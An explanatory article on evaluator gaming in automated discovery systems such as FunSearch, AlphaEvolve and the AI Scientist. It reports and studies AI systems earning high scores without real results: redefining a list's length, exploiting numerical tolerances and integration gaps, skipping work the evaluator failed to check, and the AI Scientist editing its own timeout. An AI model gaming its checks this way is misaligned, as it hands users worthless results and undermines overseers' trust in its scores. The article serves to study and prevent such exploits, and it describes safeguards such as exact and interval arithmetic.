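# Evaluator gaming in automated discovery systems such as FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the AI Scientist

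## What are automated discovery systems, and what counts as gaming their evaluator?

An automated discovery system is software that pairs a language model with an automatic score. The model proposes programs or experiments, and the software runs them and uses their scores to choose which ones to keep and build on. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are examples in mathematics and computing. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, applies a looser version of the idea to machine-learning research. Such systems have found mathematical objects that beat the best previously known ones, but they also sometimes earn a high score for something worthless. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mathematician whose AlphaEvolve run had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Scoring code that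 checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the new type supplies.

Evaluator gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, occurs when a system gets a higher score without producing the result the user intended.

### The loop

The user supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator, the code (or sometimes the model) that runs a candidate and scores it. A candidate is whatever the system submits for scoring, usually a program, sometimes a mathematical construction or an experiment. The harness is the software around the language model that builds prompts, runs candidates, enforces limits and keeps records. It repeats one cycle. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, favouring high scorers, and sends the model a prompt containing the parent and, typically, other past programs and their scores. The model returns changed code, either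 a complete function or a list of edits. The harness applies the changes, runs the new program, scores the output, and stores the program and its score in the database. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the cycle in six lines of pseudocode.

The loop does not need to train the model. FunSearch uses an off-the-shelf model with frozen weights, so whatever progress a run makes sits in the database, and a good deal depends on the rule for choosing parents. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, give that rule exactly. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands. Within an island it groups together the programs that earn identical scores on every test input, and it picks group *i* with probability

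$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and $T$ is a "temperature" that sets how greedy the choice is. A group that outscores another by $T$ has about 2.7 times its chance. The temperature falls as the island fills with programs, which makes the choice greedier, and then jumps back up. Within the chosen group, shorter programs get better odds. Every four hours FunSearch also deletes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the top program of a survivor. Apart from its length, almost the only thing about a program that affects its chance of having descendants is its score.

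### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the AI Scientist

FunSearch evolves one short function inside a program that otherwise stays fixed. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors of length *n*, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The goal is to find the largest such collection. For *n* = 8, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, too many to search by brute force. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a skeleton that starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that can be added without making any three vectors sum to zero. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities. Four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

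The skeleton also checks each vector before adding it, so the cap set is valid whatever numbers the priority function returns, and a bad function just produces a small one. Unless a candidate interferes with the surrounding code, it can do little to raise its score except find a bigger set.

AlphaEvolve removes much of that confinement so that the model can change more of the code. The user puts marker comments around any blocks of a codebase, and the model may rewrite everything between the markers. A function called `evaluate`, which is outside the markers, returns one or more numbers for the system to maximise. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the user provides a problem statement, an initial program and this evaluation function, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. For mathematical problems the function is often very simple. It might run the candidate program to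 get a graph, check that the graph has the required property, and return the graph's size. Users can also add scores from a separate language model for qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity.

Often the candidate is itself a search program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call this "search mode". Each candidate receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, to improve on it, and is scored on the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of quick trials.

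The two DeepMind systems differ a good deal in scale, as a comparison by Novikov and colleagues sets out:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function | an entire code file |
| Size of the evolving code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Model samples per result | millions | thousands |
| Time per evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
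| Context in the prompt | previous solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores optimised | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve makes fewer attempts than FunSearch and uses far more computing time on each, up to about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm recursively. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had helped solve some of the open questions Paul Erdős left behind.

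As programs have grown longer, they have become harder to check. A mathematician can read a 15-line priority function quickly, but by the time of Bäuerle and colleagues' study, a run could last several days and leave tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Users mostly judged progress from the score chart and pictures of the constructions. This is sensible, but it means that a program that earns its score in a strange way can go unread for some time.

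The AI Scientist is a different sort of system, one that produces research papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) divides the work into four phases: generating ideas, running experiments, writing the manuscript and reviewing it. In the template-based mode, the system starts from human-written code for a small training run. It plans up to five experiments, and a coding assistant edits the code to run them. If an experiment crashes, the assistant sees the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. Each experiment is limited to two hours. In the template-free mode, the system writes its own code and explores many variants in a branching tree, with a limit of one hour per variant.

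Language models, rather than a formula, score all this. In the template-free mode, OpenAI's GPT-4o inspects the plots and guides the choice of which experiments to extend, and a language model acting as evaluator picks the most promising variant at the end of each stage. An "Automated Reviewer", also built on a language model, then grades the paper on a conference's official form. The original paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), describes adding the finished idea and its review to an archive before the process repeats, so the review can influence the next round of ideas. A table in *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven comparable systems and marks only this first version of the AI Scientist as covering every stage from hypothesis to peer review.

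On papers from 2025, after its model's training data ended, the automated reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions had a balanced accuracy of 66% (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers), the same as human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans, who judged a different pool of submissions. A reviewer that errs towards acceptance is easier to satisfy with weak work. Lu and colleagues also picked three generated manuscripts and sent them to a workshop with human reviewers. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, though the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions.

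### Gaming, bugs and overfitting

The proxy score is the number that a system optimises. The true objective is what the user wants that number to represent, such as a large cap set or a sound piece of research. Evaluator gaming raises the proxy score without achieving the true objective. Bäuerle and colleagues define reward hacking in nearly the same way and call it a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments.

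The definition rightly leaves out motive, because an edit that inflates the score by accident gets the same boost from the selection rule as a deliberate one and leaves the user with the same useless result. Descriptions of these cases often include words like "trick" and "cheat", which suggest a plan, and the model's own comments may sometimes show one.

Gaming takes two forms. In loophole exploitation, the evaluator runs unaltered but rewards something it should not. Georgiev and colleagues mention evaluators that replaced a condition such as "positive everywhere" with a check at separate points, so a function could pass even if it dipped below zero between them. In evaluator tampering, the candidate changes, bypasses or reads the scoring code, its data or its limits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces a code edit in which the AI Scientist changed its own timeout, which counts as tampering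 if the harness relied on that timeout.

The list with the false length is a borderline case between the two. It counts as exploitation because no line of the evaluator changed, but the candidate did alter what one of those lines returned. AlphaEvolve's ban on editing `evaluate` protects only the text of that function. The function must still call the candidate's code and handle whatever object it returns, and Python puts few limits on how that object can behave.

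A bug counts as gaming only when it is the reason for a higher score. Most bugs lower the score or produce no score at all; FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid output. Lu and colleagues list many ordinary errors by the AI Scientist, including wrong implementations of the main idea, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. A coding mistake that makes a method look better than it is would count as gaming if it led the reviewer model to give the paper a higher score, but not if the reviewer marked the paper down.

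Overfitting is harder to separate from gaming. A program overfits when it does well on the cases used to score it and poorly on others of the same kind. The usual safeguard is a held-out evaluation, a second test that the system never sees during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran one for bin packing, the problem of fitting items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. They evolved a packing rule on generated examples, then tested it on four standard datasets. On the first, whose problems had the same number of items as the training examples, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for the common "best fit" rule. On the dataset whose problems had the most items, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The evolved rule's advantage therefore held on unseen problems, and it grew on problems larger than any used in the search.

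Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an *n* × *n* grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. For *n* = 2025, an easy construction uses 4,048 tiles and the best possible one uses 2,112. They prompted AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and erratic for other values of *n*.

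It makes more sense to call the tiling case poor generalisation, though it could count as gaming on a literal reading of the definition, since the prompt asked for all *n*. Every tiling that earned a score was valid and had the number of tiles the evaluator counted, so the score was correct for the cases it covered. In the list case, the score was false even for the cases it covered. A program that returns memorised answers is harder to classify, because it depends on where the answers came from. It is tampering if the program read them from the evaluator's files, and overfitting if thousands of rounds of selection slowly fitted the program to the test cases.

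It can also be hard to identify "the result the user intended" because the user may not have settled on one. Bäuerle and colleagues found that their 11 mathematicians often had not. Over more than 2,300 experiments, they typically launched a short run, looked at the results, saw that the objective had left something out, and started again. Some of what they called cheating was a correct answer to a badly posed question. A workable test is to imagine showing the user the candidate with an honest account of how it got its score. If the user would no longer accept the score as a measure of what they wanted, the evaluator guided the search poorly, regardless of who was at fault.

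### What makes a system semi-open

Discovery systems are semi-open, meaning they can write arbitrary code but work on one stated task with one fixed way of scoring it. They sit between game-playing programs and general agents. A program playing a board game can only choose from a list of legal moves and cannot tamper with the scoring. A general agent is a language model with tools that carries out varied tasks for its users, often with no complete automatic score.

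A system's openness depends on what it can read, write and run. FunSearch's model reads two earlier versions of a function, without the functions that precede them in the file, and writes the body of a third. That code runs under fixed time and memory limits. AlphaEvolve's model may also read the problem statement, past scores, program outputs and any research papers the user attaches. It can rewrite large parts of a codebase, and the result may run for hours. The AI Scientist is the most open of the three. It searches the literature, loads public datasets, reads its own error logs, and writes both the experiments and the report of their results. It also picks its own research question within a field that the user names, so "one stated task" fits it only loosely.

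Automated discovery systems are a practical place to study how general agents will treat their own scorers. The evaluator is often a short piece of code that anyone can inspect, the database preserves the candidates and their scores, and a held-out test can often establish whether a gain was real. The findings may not apply to general agents, however, because those agents seldom work under such conditions. An evolutionary search that tries thousands of variants may also reach a loophole by a route that a single agent working on a single task would never take.

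## Why does search against a score find loopholes?

Automated search found loopholes in scores long before language models wrote the candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs buggy software by mutating it and favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. When the score included a limit on processor use, it produced programs that slept forever. In another experiment, the score measured how closely the output matched some target files. One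 candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all the other candidates.

GenProg had no understanding of its tests. Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a gap in a measure is often simpler than doing what the measure stands for, and returning an empty list takes less code than sorting correctly. This is why a blind search can find loopholes. It then keeps them because they score well.

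### Picking the best candidate also picks errors

Write a candidate's proxy score as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the evaluator's error. The search sees only $U$. The candidate with the highest $U$ probably has a high $V$, but it probably has a high $X$ too, since both raise the score. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error.

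Search can favor programs whose scores overstate their ability even when the evaluator has no loophole, only noise. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used several search methods to design "scaffolds", which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The score was accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems. The winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's competition, while a simple majority vote, which no search had picked for its score, lost about 5%. The new problems were probably harder, but the winners also did worse when the researchers re-ran them more times on the original problems, so some of their success had been luck.

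Luck of this sort is modest, whereas a loophole can make $X$ enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are, assuming that error is independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. If extreme errors are rare enough, raising the score required for acceptance keeps raising the true quality of the accepted candidates. If the error is "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values are more common, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the accepted candidates end up no better on average than unselected ones. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the language-model scorers that Kwa and colleagues tested. Scoring code can have much larger errors. In Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, runs without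 a check for exploits recorded scores above ten billion on a circle-packing problem where good solutions score about 2.636.

Suppose quality and ordinary error follow the same bell curve, but one candidate in a thousand, of average quality, hits a loophole that gives it a fixed score no candidate can reach without the loophole. If candidates hit it independently, the probability that at least one of $N$ does is $1 - 0.999^N$. The last column gives the winner's true quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

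| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one hit | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

The first hundred candidates improve the result. By a thousand, it is on average worse than it was at ten, even though the best recorded score never falls.

The chances are not really independent, because candidates in one run share ancestors, though separate runs are closer to independent. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems forty times each on several tasks, with 200 rounds per run. One task was to order database transactions to finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that a schedule did not repeat a transaction, but not that it included every one. In two of the forty runs of a system called AdaEvolve, the best program scheduled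 only one transaction from each workload of 100. The expected best score was 4,766 for one run and 21,277 for forty. At a rate of two in forty, a researcher has a 5% chance of seeing the exploit in one run and a 14% chance of seeing it in three.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare policies, which are rules for how an agent behaves; here a policy can stand for a candidate program. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected proxy score and $J_2$ its expected true score. The pair of scores is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

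$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In plain words, switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse result above a better one, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Roughly, leaving things out is safe only when everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. The transaction evaluator failed this test badly because it left out whether the work got done.

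A proxy is almost never unhackable in this sense if the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two scores is constant. For a finite set of policies, they proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is informative and differs from the true objective. Programs up to a given length form a finite set, so the second result is closer to the situation of a discovery system. However, it does not guarantee that the proxy the user has written is unhackable.

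Skalse and colleagues say their definition is strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". One bad pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. Whether a hackable score does any damage depends on how likely the search is to reach the bad candidate and on what happens afterwards.

### How one exploit takes over

Once the search finds an exploit, it can use that program as a parent for new candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, which took its settings from OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, used five islands, each holding at most five programs. For 70% of new candidates, the parent comes from the top 20% of an island, which is a single program when the island is full. If that program is an exploit, its children all inherit the exploit, and each child replaces a lower-scoring program, the exploit fills the island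 after about five new candidates on average. If only half the children inherit it, this takes about ten. After every 50 candidates, the harness copies each island's best programs to its neighbours in a ring, so the exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds of copying.

FunSearch uses a different rule, but it would have the same problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues' formula for choosing parents makes one group of programs about 22,000 times as likely to be selected as another if its score is higher by ten times the temperature. The resets every four hours would then spread the exploit to other islands. An island with an unbeatable score always survives a reset, and FunSearch reseeds each deleted island from a randomly chosen survivor. The number of islands with the exploit therefore doubles at each reset, on average, until every survivor has it.

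In evolutionary computing, the takeover time is how long the best solution takes to fill a population by selection alone. Stronger selection shortens it, as *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) explains. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) gives it as proportional to $\mu \log \mu$ for a population of size $\mu$ in a simple algorithm that adds one offspring at a time. The takeover time therefore grows only slightly faster than the population size.

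This also happens in real runs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transaction-scheduling runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produces.

### Two routes to an exploit

An exploit has to appear before selection can spread it. A change made for another reason may exploit a loophole by accident, or the model may write an exploit in response to signs in the prompt, the code or an error message that the evaluator is easy to satisfy. GenProg could only have found exploits by accident. FunSearch's model was not much better equipped to respond to such signs, since its prompt contained little besides two old versions of one function, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source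 of varied programs that makes little use of context.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the search probably found a loophole by accident. A language model stores information about the text it has read in a "KV cache", and the task was to evolve a rule for deciding which entries to keep when most had to be discarded. One line of the program moved the *k* most useful entries to the end of a list and then cut off the rest with `[-k:]`. In two of four runs, an edit dropped those five characters. The program then kept every entry and scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression. With the cut restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The mistake is easy to make and the model was logged as running without reasoning, which both suggest an accident, but there is some doubt because the same mistake won in two of the four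 runs.

Ishibashi and colleagues' results point towards the second route. In some of their runs, a second agent inspected every candidate and barred suspected exploits from becoming parents. GPT-5.2-Codex kept producing exploits, while the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced none. Barred programs have no descendants, so unless the inspector missed many exploits, the stronger model was writing new ones rather than inheriting old ones. This isn't proof, because a stronger model may also make more ambitious edits, which could open more loopholes by accident.

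*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that letting a model rewrite a whole file makes reward hacking more frequent and more subtle than restricting it to small edits. This would be expected whether models find loopholes by accident or on purpose. One program in that work caught the error raised by an undefined memory limit and carried on, so the limit never applied. The model may have planned this, but models also catch errors out of habit, as do the programmers whose code they were trained on.

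The finished code often isn't enough to settle the question. The model's reasoning can settle it if the harness saved that reasoning and the trick is described there before any score came back. A comment in the code is weaker evidence, because the model may be explaining a change it made for other reasons. The absence of any mention shows very little.

It would be better to run an experiment that samples the model another thousand times, using the parent program and prompt from just before the exploit appeared. Half of the prompts would show the evaluator's code and half would hide it, and some would also forbid the trick. If the model exploits what it reads, the exploit should appear far more often when the code is visible and less often when the prompt forbids it. An accidental error like the missing `[-k:]` should appear about equally often in all conditions.

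### How much is selection and how much the model?

Oved and colleagues' token study, published in October 2026, allows a rough comparison between evolutionary search and independent sampling. It covers 600 runs by three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using GPT-5-mini. The same model also wrote 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. An evolved candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt includes earlier programs. With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution's results were at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and system, and slightly worse in one of those 12. They were 23–28% better in the other three pairings, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of spreading points out inside a triangle.

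Gideoni and colleagues tested a baseline that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. On a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, although ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each.

Other tasks do benefit from evolving the best candidates. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), independently sampled designs for one task succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the evolved design, and even the best of the 30 samples fell far short. Thirty is a small pool next to 8,000, but the gap is very wide. The benefit also depends on the model. On the three computer-systems tasks in the token study, evolution's average margin was about 2% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

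Legitimate progress therefore often comes mostly from the model. Independent sampling can still exploit loopholes, because someone picks the sample with the highest score, which is the procedure described in the table above. Unlike in evolutionary search, though, later samples don't build on the exploit.

It is less clear whether breeding also helps a search *find* an exploit. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's result on transaction scheduling was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, which implies that none of the 8,000 independent samples had reached the exploit's score. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs reached it with the same number of candidates. This is weak evidence that breeding helps, because if each independent sample had a two-in-8,000 chance of hitting the exploit, there would still be a 14% chance that all of them missed it. EvoX, another evolutionary system, also did not end up with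 the exploit in any of its forty runs.

The evidence that the model matters is somewhat stronger. With GPT-5-mini, the winning program skipped transactions in 3 of 120 runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs scheduled every transaction, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the two models were equally prone to the exploit.

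## Which loopholes did AlphaEvolve find in mathematical problems?

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and they explain how some of its exploits worked. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

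The paper reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in a problem's setup instead of solving it. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, wrote in his blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's verification code. Neither account gives the number of problems, out of 67, that had exploits. A few cases involved cheap language models used in the evaluator, but most involved ordinary code.

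### Why the scoring code had gaps

In most of the problems, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of spheres or a function with a certain integral, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. The evaluator computes that quantity, usually with a penalty for breaking the rules. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

Code of this kind has to approximate, because a computer can check a function at only finitely many points and a moving object at only finitely many instants. It also normally rounds each number to about 16 digits.

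The score also has to reward near misses, because a score of zero for everything except a perfect solution would give the search no way to tell which failures were on the right track. This partial credit is useful, but it also rewards objects that are not solutions. Bäuerle and colleagues reproduce a conversation between a mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team. The mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible, and AlphaEvolve was making no progress. The natural remedy was to give credit for cutting most of the edges, but the mathematician pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Georgiev and colleagues also found that graded scores sometimes guided the search better than all-or-nothing ones.

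### Scores better than the best possible

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For a non-negative function $f$ with total area 1, the overlap at shift $t$ is $\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx$. The goal is to maximize the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the best value lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

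AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. Numerical integration samples a curve at a finite number of points, so it overestimates the area under narrow spikes that fall on those points and misses spikes that fall between them. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths. The overlap of such a function changes linearly between consecutive multiples of the step width, so a finite sum gives its smallest value exactly, apart from rounding.

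The evaluator for a problem about triangles in graphs had a different kind of flaw. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large graph can have when it contains a given fraction of all possible edges. The exact answer is known to be a curve made of arches that meet at sharp corners. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graphs, each plotted as a point on a chart of edge density against triangle density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve was supposed to minimise. Because straight lines can pass below the arches, AlphaEvolve's area came out smaller than the area under the true curve.

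The graphs were all valid, but the straight lines between them passed below the true minimum triangle density. Between edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3, for example, the true minimum rises from 0 to 2/9 along an arch. Halfway across, the line is at 0.111, while the true minimum is 0.119. A program could therefore improve its score by choosing points so that the lines cut off as much of each arch as possible.

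Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds they could prove. The new score uses a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and takes the lowest line at each density. With only the two corner points, the halfway value is 0.222, which is far too high. The search could lower that value only by supplying real graphs in the gap, and it then converged on the correct curve.

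In both problems, a theorem showed that the score was false. Open problems often have no such theorem, so someone has to inspect the construction. On one conjecture about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results disagreed with what Georgiev and colleagues had believed was the complete answer. They inspected the polynomials and found the mistake in their own analysis.

A correct score can also be misleading. One problem concerns how small a set's collections of sums and products can both be, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a rule for all large primes, but the evaluator could only test particular ones. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found valid sets that were slightly better than the known constructions would suggest. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the sets' modest size and would become negligible for much larger primes.

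### Points almost on top of each other

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. According to Tao, the first verifier treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location.

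An invented example shows why this works. Take a circle of diameter 1. Put four points close together on one side and four more directly opposite them, with neighbouring points in each group five millionths apart. The eight points form a convex polygon. For each vertex, the four points in the opposite group are all at a distance of almost exactly 1. The true distances are $\cos(k\delta/2)$, where $\delta = 10^{-5}$ is the angle between neighbours, measured in radians from the centre, and $k$ is a whole number from 0 to 3. The largest difference between them is

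$$1 - \cos\left(\tfrac{3\delta}{2}\right) \approx \tfrac{9}{8}\,\delta^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-10}.$$

A verifier with a tolerance of one billionth would accept this polygon as a counterexample. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help much, because moving the points ten times closer together makes the distances agree a hundred times more closely. At a spacing of one billionth, the differences are too small to show up in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic.

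Georgiev and colleagues give the revised score. It first scales the polygon so that its diameter is 1. For each vertex, it sorts the distances to all the other vertices and picks the four consecutive distances with the smallest total gap. If these are $d_1, \dots, d_4$, their mean is $\bar d$, and the shortest side of the polygon is $s$, then the vertex gets

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\,\max_i \max\left(\frac{\bar d}{d_i}, \frac{d_i}{\bar d}\right).$$

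The maximum equals 1 if the four distances are identical and is larger otherwise, so a low value is good. According to the paper, the polygon's score is the minimum over its vertices, presumably after a change of sign, so that the worst vertex determines the score. Crowding the points together makes $s$ tiny and the value enormous. The eight-point polygon has a value of about 40 billion, while a regular octagon, which is far from being a counterexample, has a value of about 8.

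The square in the formula is a sensible choice. If the score used only the excess of the maximum over 1, a perfect vertex would get zero. In the eight-point polygon, that excess shrinks with the square of the spacing, so dividing it by $s$ would still reward crowding. Dividing by $s^2$ would keep the value at about 2.75 however close the points are, and the regular octagon would still win with a score of about 1.05.

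With the revised score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew was possible, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four. Georgiev and colleagues used a cruder version of the same safeguard in another Erdős problem, about sets of points that form no large convex polygon. The evaluator for that problem rejected any arrangement with two points too close together or three points too close to a straight line.

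The language model may have contributed little to the polygon exploit. Candidates in search mode are themselves search programs, and one that adjusts coordinates to make distances more equal could move the points together without any model having generated the idea.

### Sofas that pass through walls and cylinders that barely cross

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of shifts and rotations. The evaluator then computed the largest sofa that could follow that path by starting with a sofa that filled the corridor and removing every point that left the corridor along the way.

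If the evaluator checks only the listed positions, a sofa can pass through a wall between two of them, an error known in video games as clipping. If a path had only two positions, one in each arm of the corridor, the evaluator would accept a plank 1 unit wide and 100 units long because it fits in each arm. The plank's area is 100, while the true maximum is about 2.22.

To prevent this, the team used a conservative score that counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. For a three-dimensional version of the problem, they represented the sofa as a cloud of points and smoothed the path so that each step was very small. Small steps made a proof possible because a point cannot cross a wall during a step if it starts farther from every wall than any point can move in that step. They could not rely on standard software for intersecting solid shapes because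 it was slow and built up errors that were hard to control.

The conservative scoring had little effect on the results. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible flat sofa. In three dimensions, it found a sofa with a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, while the two earlier candidates had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the new sofa's actual volume at 1.84, about 0.03 more than its score. Tao describes the score as a way to prevent clipping but doesn't say whether AlphaEvolve ever produced a sofa that clipped.

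The touching-cylinders problem also had a preventive rule. It asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the evaluator added up $(2 - d)^2$ over all pairs, where $d$ is the distance between the two axes, and AlphaEvolve tried to bring the total to zero.

Nearly parallel axes are a problem for this score because the usual formula for the distance between two lines divides one number by another, and both approach zero as the lines become parallel. At an angle of $10^{-12}$ radians, rounding errors in the sixteenth digit can change the computed distance by about one part in ten thousand. An optimiser could then search for arrangements in which these errors make the distances appear correct. Two such lines also come closest to each other roughly a trillion units away.

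Georgiev and colleagues therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100, which in practice rules out such small angles. It also rules out some valid answers, since infinite cylinders can touch anywhere. Under this rule, AlphaEvolve reduced the total error for seven cylinders to about $10^{-23}$ in two hours. Mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible, using computations that took months. For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the error below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the limit.

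### Exact and interval arithmetic

Tao recommends replacing ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, with exact or interval arithmetic. Exact arithmetic keeps numbers as whole numbers or fractions, so one third stays one third. Interval arithmetic represents each number by a range that is certain to contain it. If a length lies between 0.33 and 0.34, twice that length lies between 0.66 and 0.68. The evaluator counts any uncertainty against the candidate, so it would not accept that the doubled length is below 0.67, even though that might be true.

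Interval arithmetic with enough digits would show that the distances in the eight-point polygon are different. It could not confirm a real counterexample, because two overlapping ranges never prove that two numbers are equal. Proving equality requires algebra or a separate theorem.

These methods are also slower. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but "leaky" floating-point verifier with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. On a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use fractions and extra digits. Exactness can also narrow the problem. To count without rounding how often points lie on lines, they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to fractional slopes and intercepts, which excludes arrangements that no such grid can reproduce.

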